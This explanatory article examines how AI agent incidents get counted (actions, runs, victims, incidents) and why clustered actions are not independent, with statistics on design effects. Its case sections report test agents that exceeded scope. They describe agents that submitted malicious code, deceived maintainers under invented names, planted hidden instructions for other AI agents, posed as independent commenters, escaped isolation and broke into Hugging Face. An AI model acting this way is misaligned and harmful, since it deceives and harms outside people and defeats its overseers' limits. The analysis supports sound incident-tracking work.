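# Counting AI incidents: why clustered actions should not be reported as independent incidents

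## What is an AI incident, and what else gets counted in its place?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm or comes close to doing so. Databases, regulators and AI developers collect accounts of such events to find their causes and prevent repeats. The unit of analysis is what a total drawn from these records counts. The choice of unit makes little difference when a system gives one wrong answer that harms one person, but it makes a large difference with AI agents, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. One agent can do dozens of harmful things in a single job.

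In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to recover money for a late delivery. The agent opens three accounts on a trading site under made-up names and uses them to send five false complaints to two firms. Both firms pay refunds they do not owe, and four newspapers report the affair. Depending on what is counted, the total can accurately be one incident, two firms harmed, four news reports, or eight actions (three accounts opened and five complaints sent).

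| Unit of analysis | Meaning | Total in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that carries out a task by acting on the world | 1 |
| Run | One attempt by an agent at a task, from start to stop, with its own record | 1 |
| Victim | A person or organisation that suffered harm | 2 |
| Report | A document that describes an incident | 4 |
| Action | One distinct thing an agent did, such as opening an account or sending a message | 8 |
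| Incident | A bounded event or traceable episode in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm | Depends on the grouping rule |

Anyone with the agent's log and the four newspapers could fill in most of the right-hand column and get the same figures. The boundaries of an action are slightly unclear. Opening an account, for example, means filling in a form, choosing a password and confirming an email address, and somebody has to decide to count these steps as one action. The boundaries of an incident are much less clear, because they depend on a grouping rule, which is the stated test for deciding whether two actions belong to the same incident. The invented case is one incident if the rule is "same run" and two if the rule is "same victim". Under the second rule, the accounts don't clearly belong to either incident, because they were used against both firms.

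Real cases produce the same spread of figures. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 122 runs, 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned actions, 19 such actions and one declared security incident. AISI wrote that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents". It also used several terms for the same things. In its post, the 19 are "actions" in one paragraph and "cases" in another. Its technical report, as quoted in Willison's weblog post *Incident Report* (2026), uses "instances" for the actions and "evaluation attempts" for the runs. A reader who saw only one of these documents could easily mistake an instance for an incident.

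Reports are the easiest unit to mistake for incidents, because they are what a newspaper search returns. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, has kept the two separate from the start. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that presented the database, describes a system in which each incident has a number that links all the reports about it. By 2024 the catalogue held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or roughly four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Damaging or sensational incidents attract more coverage, so the total number of reports partly measures what journalists found interesting.

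A campaign is a larger unit, a bounded operation made up of several smaller events with common actors, tools and objectives. Paeth and colleagues give Russian disinformation as an example. The database has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and other entries for long-running influence operations that contain many pieces of false material. Adding up the entries gives one video the same weight as one operation.

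### Rates and independence

A total alone cannot show how often incidents happen. To measure that, we have to divide the total by exposure, the number of opportunities for an incident, such as runs or hours of use. Aviation has long done this. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* cites an 81-fold fall in air-travel deaths since 1970 after adjustment for passenger miles. Without that adjustment, the growth of flying would hide much of the improvement. The unit counted also has to suit the unit of exposure. In AISI's case, 10 runs out of 122 is a share of runs, about 8 per cent. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs instead gives the average number of actions per run. Readers may mistake that average for the share of runs that went wrong, and a single run with many actions can raise it.

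Two events are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, as with two separate coin tosses. The five messages in the busy run of the invented case are not independent. The agent needed an account before it could send any of them, and once it had settled on false complaints as its method, a fifth message was far more likely than the first had been. Eight actions that follow from one decision are much weaker evidence about how readily agents cheat than eight independent actions would be, and perhaps not much stronger than a single action.

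### Two definitions of an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's working definition of an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record public claims and do not adjudicate them.

An episode counts as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, Atherton and McGregor would usually not count it as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

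The other widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many policymakers have borrowed. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. They list four kinds:

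- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but the database classifies near harm as an incident. In aviation, a crash with deaths or substantial damage is an "accident" and a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", so an aviation incident is closer to the OECD's hazard than to its incident.

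The difference can decide whether a case is counted. AISI found no evidence that its agents had caused real-world harm, and in the most serious sequence a human maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code that an agent had submitted. This looks like near harm, which the database counts as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it looks like a hazard if AISI is right that there was no harm. Counting OECD-style forms would not settle the matter, because the severity field in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) runs from "hazard" up to "disaster". A total of completed forms would therefore mix events that caused harm with events that only could have.

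### Qualifying is not bounding

An editor can use either definition to decide whether an episode belongs in the records, but neither is enough to determine where one incident ends and the next begins.

The two cheated firms show why. The agent's whole run meets the OECD definition, because it is a series of events and Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property. Its dealings with each firm also meet the definition on their own, and arguably so does each message that helped to extract a refund. These candidates overlap, and the definition has no rule for choosing among them.

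The phrase "series of events" in the OECD wording makes the total depend more on how incidents are grouped. Perset and Aranda note that the phrase is there because smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one. A serious incident can therefore contain smaller ones that also qualify as incidents. Five small incidents and the serious one they add up to could be counted in a register as one, five or six.

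The later reporting framework leaves it to whoever fills in the form to decide what counts as one incident. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The form has a field for the date of the first known occurrence, an optional one for the number of people or organisations affected, and another for the interaction of several AI systems. It has no field for the date the episode ended, the number of runs or actions, or the submitter's reason for treating the whole as one incident. One careful person could submit a single form and another could submit five for the same events, and both would have followed the instructions.

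Atherton and McGregor use a five-part test to decide what to include and separate rules to decide whether new material belongs to an existing record. The test requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The specific event can be a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of occurrences, so again both the single message and the whole run can meet this requirement.

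This difficulty is older than agents. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. The incident would start when the faulty component entered the process, but nobody can say precisely when that was. The end of the harm is also hard to date, because many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsolved when a single incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

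The gap causes problems when someone adds up the records or compares this year's total with last year's. For some other purposes it does no harm. A hospital deciding whether to investigate an event, for example, only needs to know whether the event qualifies.

### Why agents make the boundary harder to draw

A chatbot's wrong answer has clear boundaries, with one input, one output, and usually one person who relied on it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an agent incident, which unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses, memory reads and writes, and interactions with the environment. Repeats were already a problem with older systems, since one flaw in a popular chatbot can mislead thousands of users in the same way. With agents, the problem appears within a single run. Tools, which for Ezell and colleagues include browsers,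 coding environments and bank accounts, let the agent change something in the world at each step, so any step may do harm that would count as an incident on its own.

When an investigator groups the steps by cause, the number of incidents depends on how far back the investigator traces the causes. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent incident as the end of a causal chain that starts with choices in training and design, continues through the conditions of the particular task, and ends with the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. They note that one design flaw can cause whole classes of incidents, and give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Grouping by the update and grouping by conversation are both ways of grouping by common cause, but the first gives one incident that includes every harmful conversation with the model,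 while the second may give thousands.

Copies of an agent can also run in parallel. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reporting on such systems is subject to the problems of distributed computing, including delays, unsynchronized clocks and inconsistent data across instances. If investigators cannot establish which of two actions came first, they will struggle to show that one led to the other. Even the term "one agent" is imprecise, since an agent may itself comprise several models or other AI systems. The OECD definition covers harm that arises from the interaction of two or more systems, including agents, so such an episode can qualify as an incident, but the definition does not specify how many incidents to count.

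During AISI's test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other artefacts, and later agents found and used them. Each of those agents had its own run and record, so a count by run would treat their actions as separate even though what the first agent left behind connected them.

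AISI could see the connection because it held the records of all 122 runs. Outside a test, different companies are likely to hold the records. In an example from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), agent A passes infectious code or prompts to agent B, and A's deployer would not observe the effect on B. B's deployer might then report an incident with no known origin, while A's deployer reports nothing or reports a separate incident. The connection can also be lost when old logs are deleted. EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced in small steps. The remaining logs may then cover only the later steps, and an investigator could not tell from them that the compromise began earlier.

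## How were the agent incidents of 2026 counted?

Between July and September 2026, AISI and four AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber-security tests. Their published figures counted different things, from single actions to whole incidents. They seldom explained how they grouped actions into incidents, so readers usually have to infer this by comparing the figures.

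### AISI: 19 actions and one declared incident

In AISI's test, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and five other models shared the remaining 44. The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in ten runs. Two came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, and the other 17 came from nine Mythos 5 runs.

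The exposure also has two descriptions. In its post, AISI first describes one challenge that it ran 122 times, and later explains that the exercise compared an existing range with a new one. The technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes, refers to 122 attempts on two challenges. Both descriptions give 122 runs, but calculating a rate for each range would require knowing how many of those runs, and how many of the ten affected ones, were on each range.

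It is also slightly unclear which actions AISI counted. Its post first describes the 19 as actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, but later as distinct actions beyond the scope of the test. According to the technical report, the 19 include cases that targeted real people and organisations, which implies that some did not. The later, wider description is probably right, because AISI also lists agents leaving messages for other agents. The figure of 19 is therefore not a reliable count of attempts against people.

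A single action in this count can cover many steps. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that summarises the technical report, describes a Mythos 5 run in which the agent created 145 code repositories, 33 releases, four public text snippets and four organisations on GitHub. Those 186 objects from one run are almost ten times the 19 actions AISI counted across all 122 runs, so AISI must have grouped similar steps into single actions. This is reasonable, since 145 separate entries for repositories would not be useful, but another reviewer could have grouped the steps in the runs' 212,840 messages differently and reached a different total.

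AISI used a different method to reach its count of one incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. The team found that an agent in one run had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and AISI declared a security incident. Its staff then reviewed all 122 runs and treated what they found in nine other runs as part of the same incident. The implied rule is one incident per evaluation and investigation. However, the single declaration mainly reflects how AISI organised its response. AISI could have made only one declaration even if the other nine runs had been unrelated to the first.

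AISI also gave a more substantial reason for not counting the 19 separately, which was that they "clustered into a few connected behaviours". It highlighted four:

- an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project
- attempts to deceive and target real people through messages and files
- attempts to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them
- collaboration between agents in different runs

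These are kinds of behaviour and don't divide the 19 actions into four incidents. AISI describes the messages to real people and the malicious code as part of the same effort, so the first two items on the list belong largely to one chain of events.

According to AISI, the 19 cases arose "primarily" from one sustained line of activity by one agent. This is hard to take literally. If every action belongs to exactly one run, and each of the nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one, then no run contained more than nine of the 17 Mythos 5 actions, which is less than half of the 19 cases. AISI may have meant the model Mythos 5 rather than one run of it. It may also have been thinking of seriousness rather than number, since the central run lasted 34.5 hours on the technical report's timeline, as Willison describes it. AISI's post does not break the 17 actions down by run, so both readings remain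 possible.

The links between runs are better documented. Chaos Labs reports that Mythos 5 exposed an access token, which works like a password, in a public place during one run. Agents in other runs found it, took control of the same GitHub account and used a shared repository as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol later recovered the token in a separate run and used the account. The 17 actions by one model and the two by the other are therefore connected, even though the models came from different developers.

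Some of the runs also shared a cause. AISI had misconfigured their task prompt, so the task wrongly appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within the permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so this error cannot be a cause common to all ten.

Outsiders have counted the incidents in this case differently. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the whole case as one incident and dates its start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. Chaos Labs arranged its account under the headings "Incident 1" to "Incident 3", although the first two cover the same run.

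### Anthropic: six runs, three incidents and then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic counted these six runs as three incidents.

| Incident | Model | Runs | Organisations entered | Other figures |
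|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 1 | Several hundred rows of production data |
| 2 | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 1 | 15 systems ran a malicious package |
| 3 | Internal research model | 1 | 1 | About 9,000 targets scanned |

Anthropic probably counted one incident per organisation. It explains that six runs made up only three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. Counting by test scenario or by model would also give three, since each incident had its own fictional scenario and its own model. The three rules would give different totals if a single run had entered two organisations, or if two models had attacked the same one.

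The four Opus 4.7 runs reached the same company because the fictional target in the test shared its name with a real website. Anthropic mentions no messages or accounts passing between the runs. Based on its description, each run made the same mistake from the same starting point. The runs in AISI's test were connected differently, because agents in later runs used what an earlier run had left behind.

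In the second incident, the model published a malicious software package that remained public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic counted the company and did not count the other 14 systems separately. Anthropic seems to count organisations whose production infrastructure a model entered, rather than systems that ran the model's code. The third incident is consistent with this, because the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and Anthropic counted only the one it broke into.

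The count also depended on Anthropic looking for incidents. It began its review after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything, so a register built from victims' reports would have missed both cases.

All three incidents came from the same fault. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments, and a misconfiguration gave those environments live internet access when Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had none. Anthropic calls these "three isolated incidents" while warning readers, fairly, not to treat them as a controlled comparison of three models. But "isolated" is a poor word for events with a common cause that Anthropic itself identifies.

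In September the total rose to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed third-party systems in January, and that this was discovered only in August. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so the new case moved the start of the series back about three months.

Anthropic had also widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training environments and from subagents (agents that work under another agent). A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the scan picked up the four known incidents again and turned up nothing else as serious, although The Next Web presents the scan as necessary to find them.

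The new total therefore counts only cases above a certain severity, and there may be milder ones that it leaves out. It also has a different denominator. The rates of three incidents in 141,006 runs and four in 481 million transcripts differ by a factor of about 2,500, but they are not directly comparable because a transcript is not the same as a run and the second search covered kinds of work that the first left out.

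Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure and Anthropic's four are unlikely to be counts of the same thing. Unless very many serious cases had come to light within weeks, the larger figure must include much milder events or be a count of much smaller units.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: about 1,200 agents and one incident

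In July 2026, agents in ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of hacking ability, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI treats the break-in as one incident.

The figures for agents come from an outside review of the records, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt conducted it for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt was from a second research group, Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of these escaped their intended isolation from one another by using a message board that OpenAI had not approved, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

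Wijk and colleagues also report that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, which means between 480 and 533 agents. This is fewer than the figure of 700 participants, so the two figures must refer to different sets of agents or different periods. Anyone who quotes one of them should say which one they are using.

There are good reasons to count these agents' work as one incident. They shared tools, credentials and results, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator. Counting each run separately would record the agents' joint operation as hundreds of incidents.

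OpenAI's grouping also covers systems owned by several organisations. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 and exploited a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Counting one incident per organisation, the rule that fits Anthropic's total, might therefore give more than one incident here. Under OpenAI's implied rule, the steps the agents took to reach Hugging Face are part of the Hugging Face incident, whoever owned the systems they used.

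### Who set the dates?

A rule based on a chain of events needs a first and a last link. OpenAI defined the dates for the outside review as 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The events around those dates look like this:

| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | OpenAI's treatment | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for one another in a shared software store during training, and reached the internet | Earlier activity | Out of scope |
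| 26 June–5 July | Took over the store during a test and caused an outage | Earlier event | In scope, discussed briefly |
| 8–13 July | Used a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | The incident | Main subject |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control in OpenAI's research environment | Outside the chain that led to Hugging Face | Out of scope |

OpenAI's findings cast some doubt on these boundaries. The agents that devised the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. On 19 July, agents from a different model recovered key material and code left over from earlier activity in the incident and used them to regain administrator access. Similar reuse is one of the main reasons for saying that the runs in the AISI case were connected.

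In a third episode, on 26 May, OpenAI's agents used login tokens they had found exposed on the internet to create a repository on Hugging Face, which was also the target of the July attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected and notes that the May episode happened during unrelated research. That is a defensible reason to leave it out, but a total of one then omits another unauthorised use of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

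The terms vary here too. OpenAI calls the May events "activity", while Wijk and colleagues call what happened in training "earlier incidents". At the start of its report, OpenAI includes the exploitation of its own research infrastructure in the July incident. Later, it places a set of actions against that infrastructure, some from 9 July, outside the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

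OpenAI had fixed the scope of the review, so the review does not settle where the incident should begin and end. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for experiments. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They also used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their totals of 1,200 and 700 are best treated as estimates.

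### What were the 17,600 actions?

Accounts of the attack often give a much larger number, about 17,600 actions, which comes from Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions "more than 17,000 recorded events" in the attacker's log. The same sentence refers to "tens of thousands" of automated actions, which suggests a larger total than the log contained.

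Hugging Face's later technical timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* are 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. They add up to 17,613, which is consistent with the published total and matches the sum in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

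Not all of the actions counted were against Hugging Face. The agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and 4,914 of the actions, or 28 per cent, took place in the two days before. Hugging Face describes a first stage in which the agents moved through other parties' infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed.

The figure is also incomplete, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it was able to reconstruct. It did this using logs from a code sandbox that the attackers had used, which it compared with its own platform's logs. The 6,280 clusters are small, averaging 2.8 actions each, and their number does not show how many incidents occurred. Hugging Face itself described one intrusion and one campaign. It later corrected the duration to about four and a half days for the recovered campaign and about two and a half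 for the activity inside its infrastructure.

Until OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they could have recorded this one incident as two. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but its staff did not at first connect the alert to the intrusion. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found one of OpenAI's hostnames and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

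### Do the breaches in Irregular's tests belong together?

Anthropic was using environments from Irregular. EDRM (2026), an organisation for electronic-discovery professionals, reported that Irregular also ran the environments in a case that Meta disclosed and in an OpenAI case of 4 August that was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta's case involved one model and one outside company.

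Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told all four developers in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. The developers then disclosed the breaches separately, with Google disclosing last.

Irregular says there was only one issue. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and by September the company was describing Google's in the same way. The developers' accounts partly support this. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. But "the same issue" could mean one faulty setting that every test inherited, which would tie the cases together more closely, or the same mistake in several separate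 environments.

On either reading, the breaches form one cluster because they share an evaluator and at least a similar fault, but that does not make them one incident. Different developers' models attacked different organisations, and Anthropic's cases alone began in January and continued into at least April. None of the reports describes agents at one developer using accounts, messages or stolen credentials from another's tests, as agents did at AISI and OpenAI. One is a reasonable count of the faults to repair, but the developers' own figures add up to at least seven breaches: four at Anthropic, and at least one each at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

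The true number may be higher. Irregular wrote in its 14 August statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that "a few interactions" with its environments had led models to take offensive actions in the real world. Nobody else used interactions as a unit. If an interaction means a run, the total at that point was at least nine (Anthropic's original six and at least one for each of the other three developers), which is more than "a few" suggests. The Record, a cyber-security news site, noted that the statement did not specify how many incidents there had been. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of using wording that made several compromises sound like one.

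A week earlier, Irregular had declined to say whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Constantin's dates are right, Irregular already knew about Google by then. The public total of three developers was too low, and only Irregular and its clients could have corrected it.

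The count is similarly unclear within a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, an automated catalogue of news about AI harms. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta under one title, but its AI-generated summary calls them "these incidents".

An outside review could establish whether there was one fault or several, but it would need Irregular's records for all its clients. Anthropic announced in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all of Anthropic's transcripts, and AISI announced plans for METR to review AISI's case. Neither plan covers Irregular's work for other developers.

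### The cases by level

A dash in the table marks a level without a figure. The final column gives the counting rule that best fits each total, and most of these rules are inferred. Adding the rows would count three incidents twice, because Anthropic's four incidents include its original three.

| Case | Exposure | Runs or agents affected | Actions | Outside parties | Incidents | Rule that fits |
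|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 runs | 10 runs | 19 | Developers on GitHub and others | 1 | Same evaluation and investigation |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | 6 runs | – | 3 organisations entered; 15 systems ran one package | 3 | Same organisation |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts | – | – | – | 4 | Same organisation, above a severity threshold |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | About 17,600 recovered | Hugging Face, with limited access to others | 1 | Same chain of events |
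| OpenAI at Irregular | – | – | – | – | At least 1 | – |
| Meta at Irregular | – | – | – | 1 company | 1 | Same organisation |
| Google at Irregular | – | – | – | – | At least 1 | – |

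## Why are actions from one run not independent events?

An agent's earlier actions in a run can make its later ones far more likely, as with the false complaints in the invented refund case. The nineteen unsanctioned actions in AISI's test should therefore not be treated as nineteen fresh trials of whether an agent stays within its instructions, and counting them instead of the ten affected runs can overstate the evidence about AI agents. Statisticians can estimate how much less information such connected actions carry if they know how the actions are grouped and how similar the actions in each group are.

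### Where the dependence comes from

One plan can produce many actions. In AISI's central run, as Chaos Labs describes it, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for names from the fictional test and found a real repository whose name contained one of the keywords. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose public email address shared a term with the test network's records. From these coincidences, the agent concluded that two strangers were part of the exercise. A diagram Willison reproduces from the technical report shows the actions that followed, including a malicious code change, emails to both maintainers under invented names, five file transfers and hidden instructions aimed at coding agents. If the first search had returned nothing, the agent would probably not have targeted these two people at all.

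In the same run, after a third person publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to defend it. The agent delayed the comment so that it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated". An analyst who counts the two accounts' comments as independent events makes much the same mistake as a maintainer who took the accounts for two separate supporters would have made.

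A single fault can also affect many runs. Chaos Labs reports that the misconfigured prompt in several of AISI's runs marked the intended entry point as out of scope, so those runs all began with the same misleading instruction. Among runs with the fault, one run going wrong may have no effect on the next. The runs are still dependent for an analyst who doesn't know about the fault, because the first failure is evidence that the others are at risk too.

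Suppose, for example, that half of all batches of tests have a faulty prompt, and that agents take unsanctioned actions in 30 per cent of runs with the faulty prompt and 2 per cent of runs without it. The overall rate is 16 per cent. But if an agent takes unsanctioned actions in one run, that batch very probably has the faulty prompt, so the chance of unsanctioned actions in another run from the same batch is about 28 per cent.

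The third source of dependence is what agents leave behind for one another, and correcting the prompt would not remove it. One example is the access token that Mythos 5 exposed in AISI's test. The message board in the Hugging Face attack is a much larger one.

What happens in one run can also reduce the number of actions in others. AISI stopped all its evaluation runs within an hour of the alert about one of them, which prevented any further actions in the rest. Some of the 122 runs may therefore have had less time to go wrong than others.

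### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The usual measure of how alike the members of a cluster are is the intraclass correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters ÷ (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

It is also the correlation between two members of the same cluster. At ρ = 0, members of the same cluster are no more alike than members of different clusters. At ρ = 1, they are identical, so observing more than one adds no information.

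In the faulty-prompt example, each batch's failure rate is 14 percentage points above or below the average of 16 per cent, so the variance between batches is 0.14², or 0.0196. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 16 per cent is 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.1344. Dividing the variance between batches by the total variance gives a ρ of about 0.15.

That looks small enough to ignore, but its effect grows with the size of the cluster. Take the mean of n observations, each with variance σ², in clusters of m. If the observations were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. In clusters, every observation also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster, and adding these covariances gives:

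variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, named by the survey statistician Leslie Kish in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. It matters in surveys because interviewing ten people on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten people across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered ones. With 40 runs in each batch, the design effect in the faulty-prompt example is nearly 7, so one batch is worth about six independent runs as evidence about the overall failure rate.

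*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the same effect in tests of Anthropic's language models. One test, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If an analyst treats the 2,500 answers as independent, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its sampling error) is 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the clustering of answers by problem raises it to 1.62 points, which is 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 answers therefore give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

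The correction varies a great deal between tests. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which means a design effect above nine. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. An analyst therefore can't borrow a standard value of ρ and has to estimate the dependence from the data. Miller's formula does this without calculating ρ at all:

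clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE is the naive standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers in the same cluster. If two answers in a cluster both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive, which increases the standard error. If answers in a cluster are unrelated, these products tend to cancel out, and the standard error stays close to the naive one.

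### Effective sample size when clusters are unequal

Agents' runs rarely contain equal numbers of actions, so the formula needs to allow for clusters of different sizes. A cluster of m actions contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of correlated actions. Adding up the pairs over all clusters gives:

effective sample size = (Σm)² ÷ [Σm + ρ(Σm² − Σm)]

When ρ = 1, this reduces to (Σm)²/Σm². Kish used an expression of the same form for surveys in which some respondents count for more than others. The expression equals the number of clusters when they are all the same size and is smaller otherwise, because a plain average over actions gives the most weight to the run with the most actions.

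Of the 19 actions that AISI listed, two came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run and the other 17 from nine Mythos 5 runs. AISI did not report in its post how many came from each Mythos 5 run. The division could be as uneven as nine actions in one run and one in each of the other eight, or as even as two in each of eight runs and one in the ninth.

| Hypothetical actions per run | Σm² | Effective sample size if ρ = 1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
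|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2 and eight 1s | 93 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 7, 3, 2 and seven 1s | 69 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| 7, three 2s and six 1s | 67 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Nine 2s and one 1 | 37 | 9.8 | 12.9 |

The middle rows are based on the claim in Hyrax's *AISI's Agents Went Off-Script* (2026) that the most severe run produced seven "live-internet events". Hyrax, which sells code-review software, does not explain whether these events are the same units as AISI's 19 actions. If they are, only the two divisions in those rows are possible. In either case, if each later action in a run only repeats what the first one showed, the 19 actions are equivalent to between 3.9 and 9.8 independent actions.

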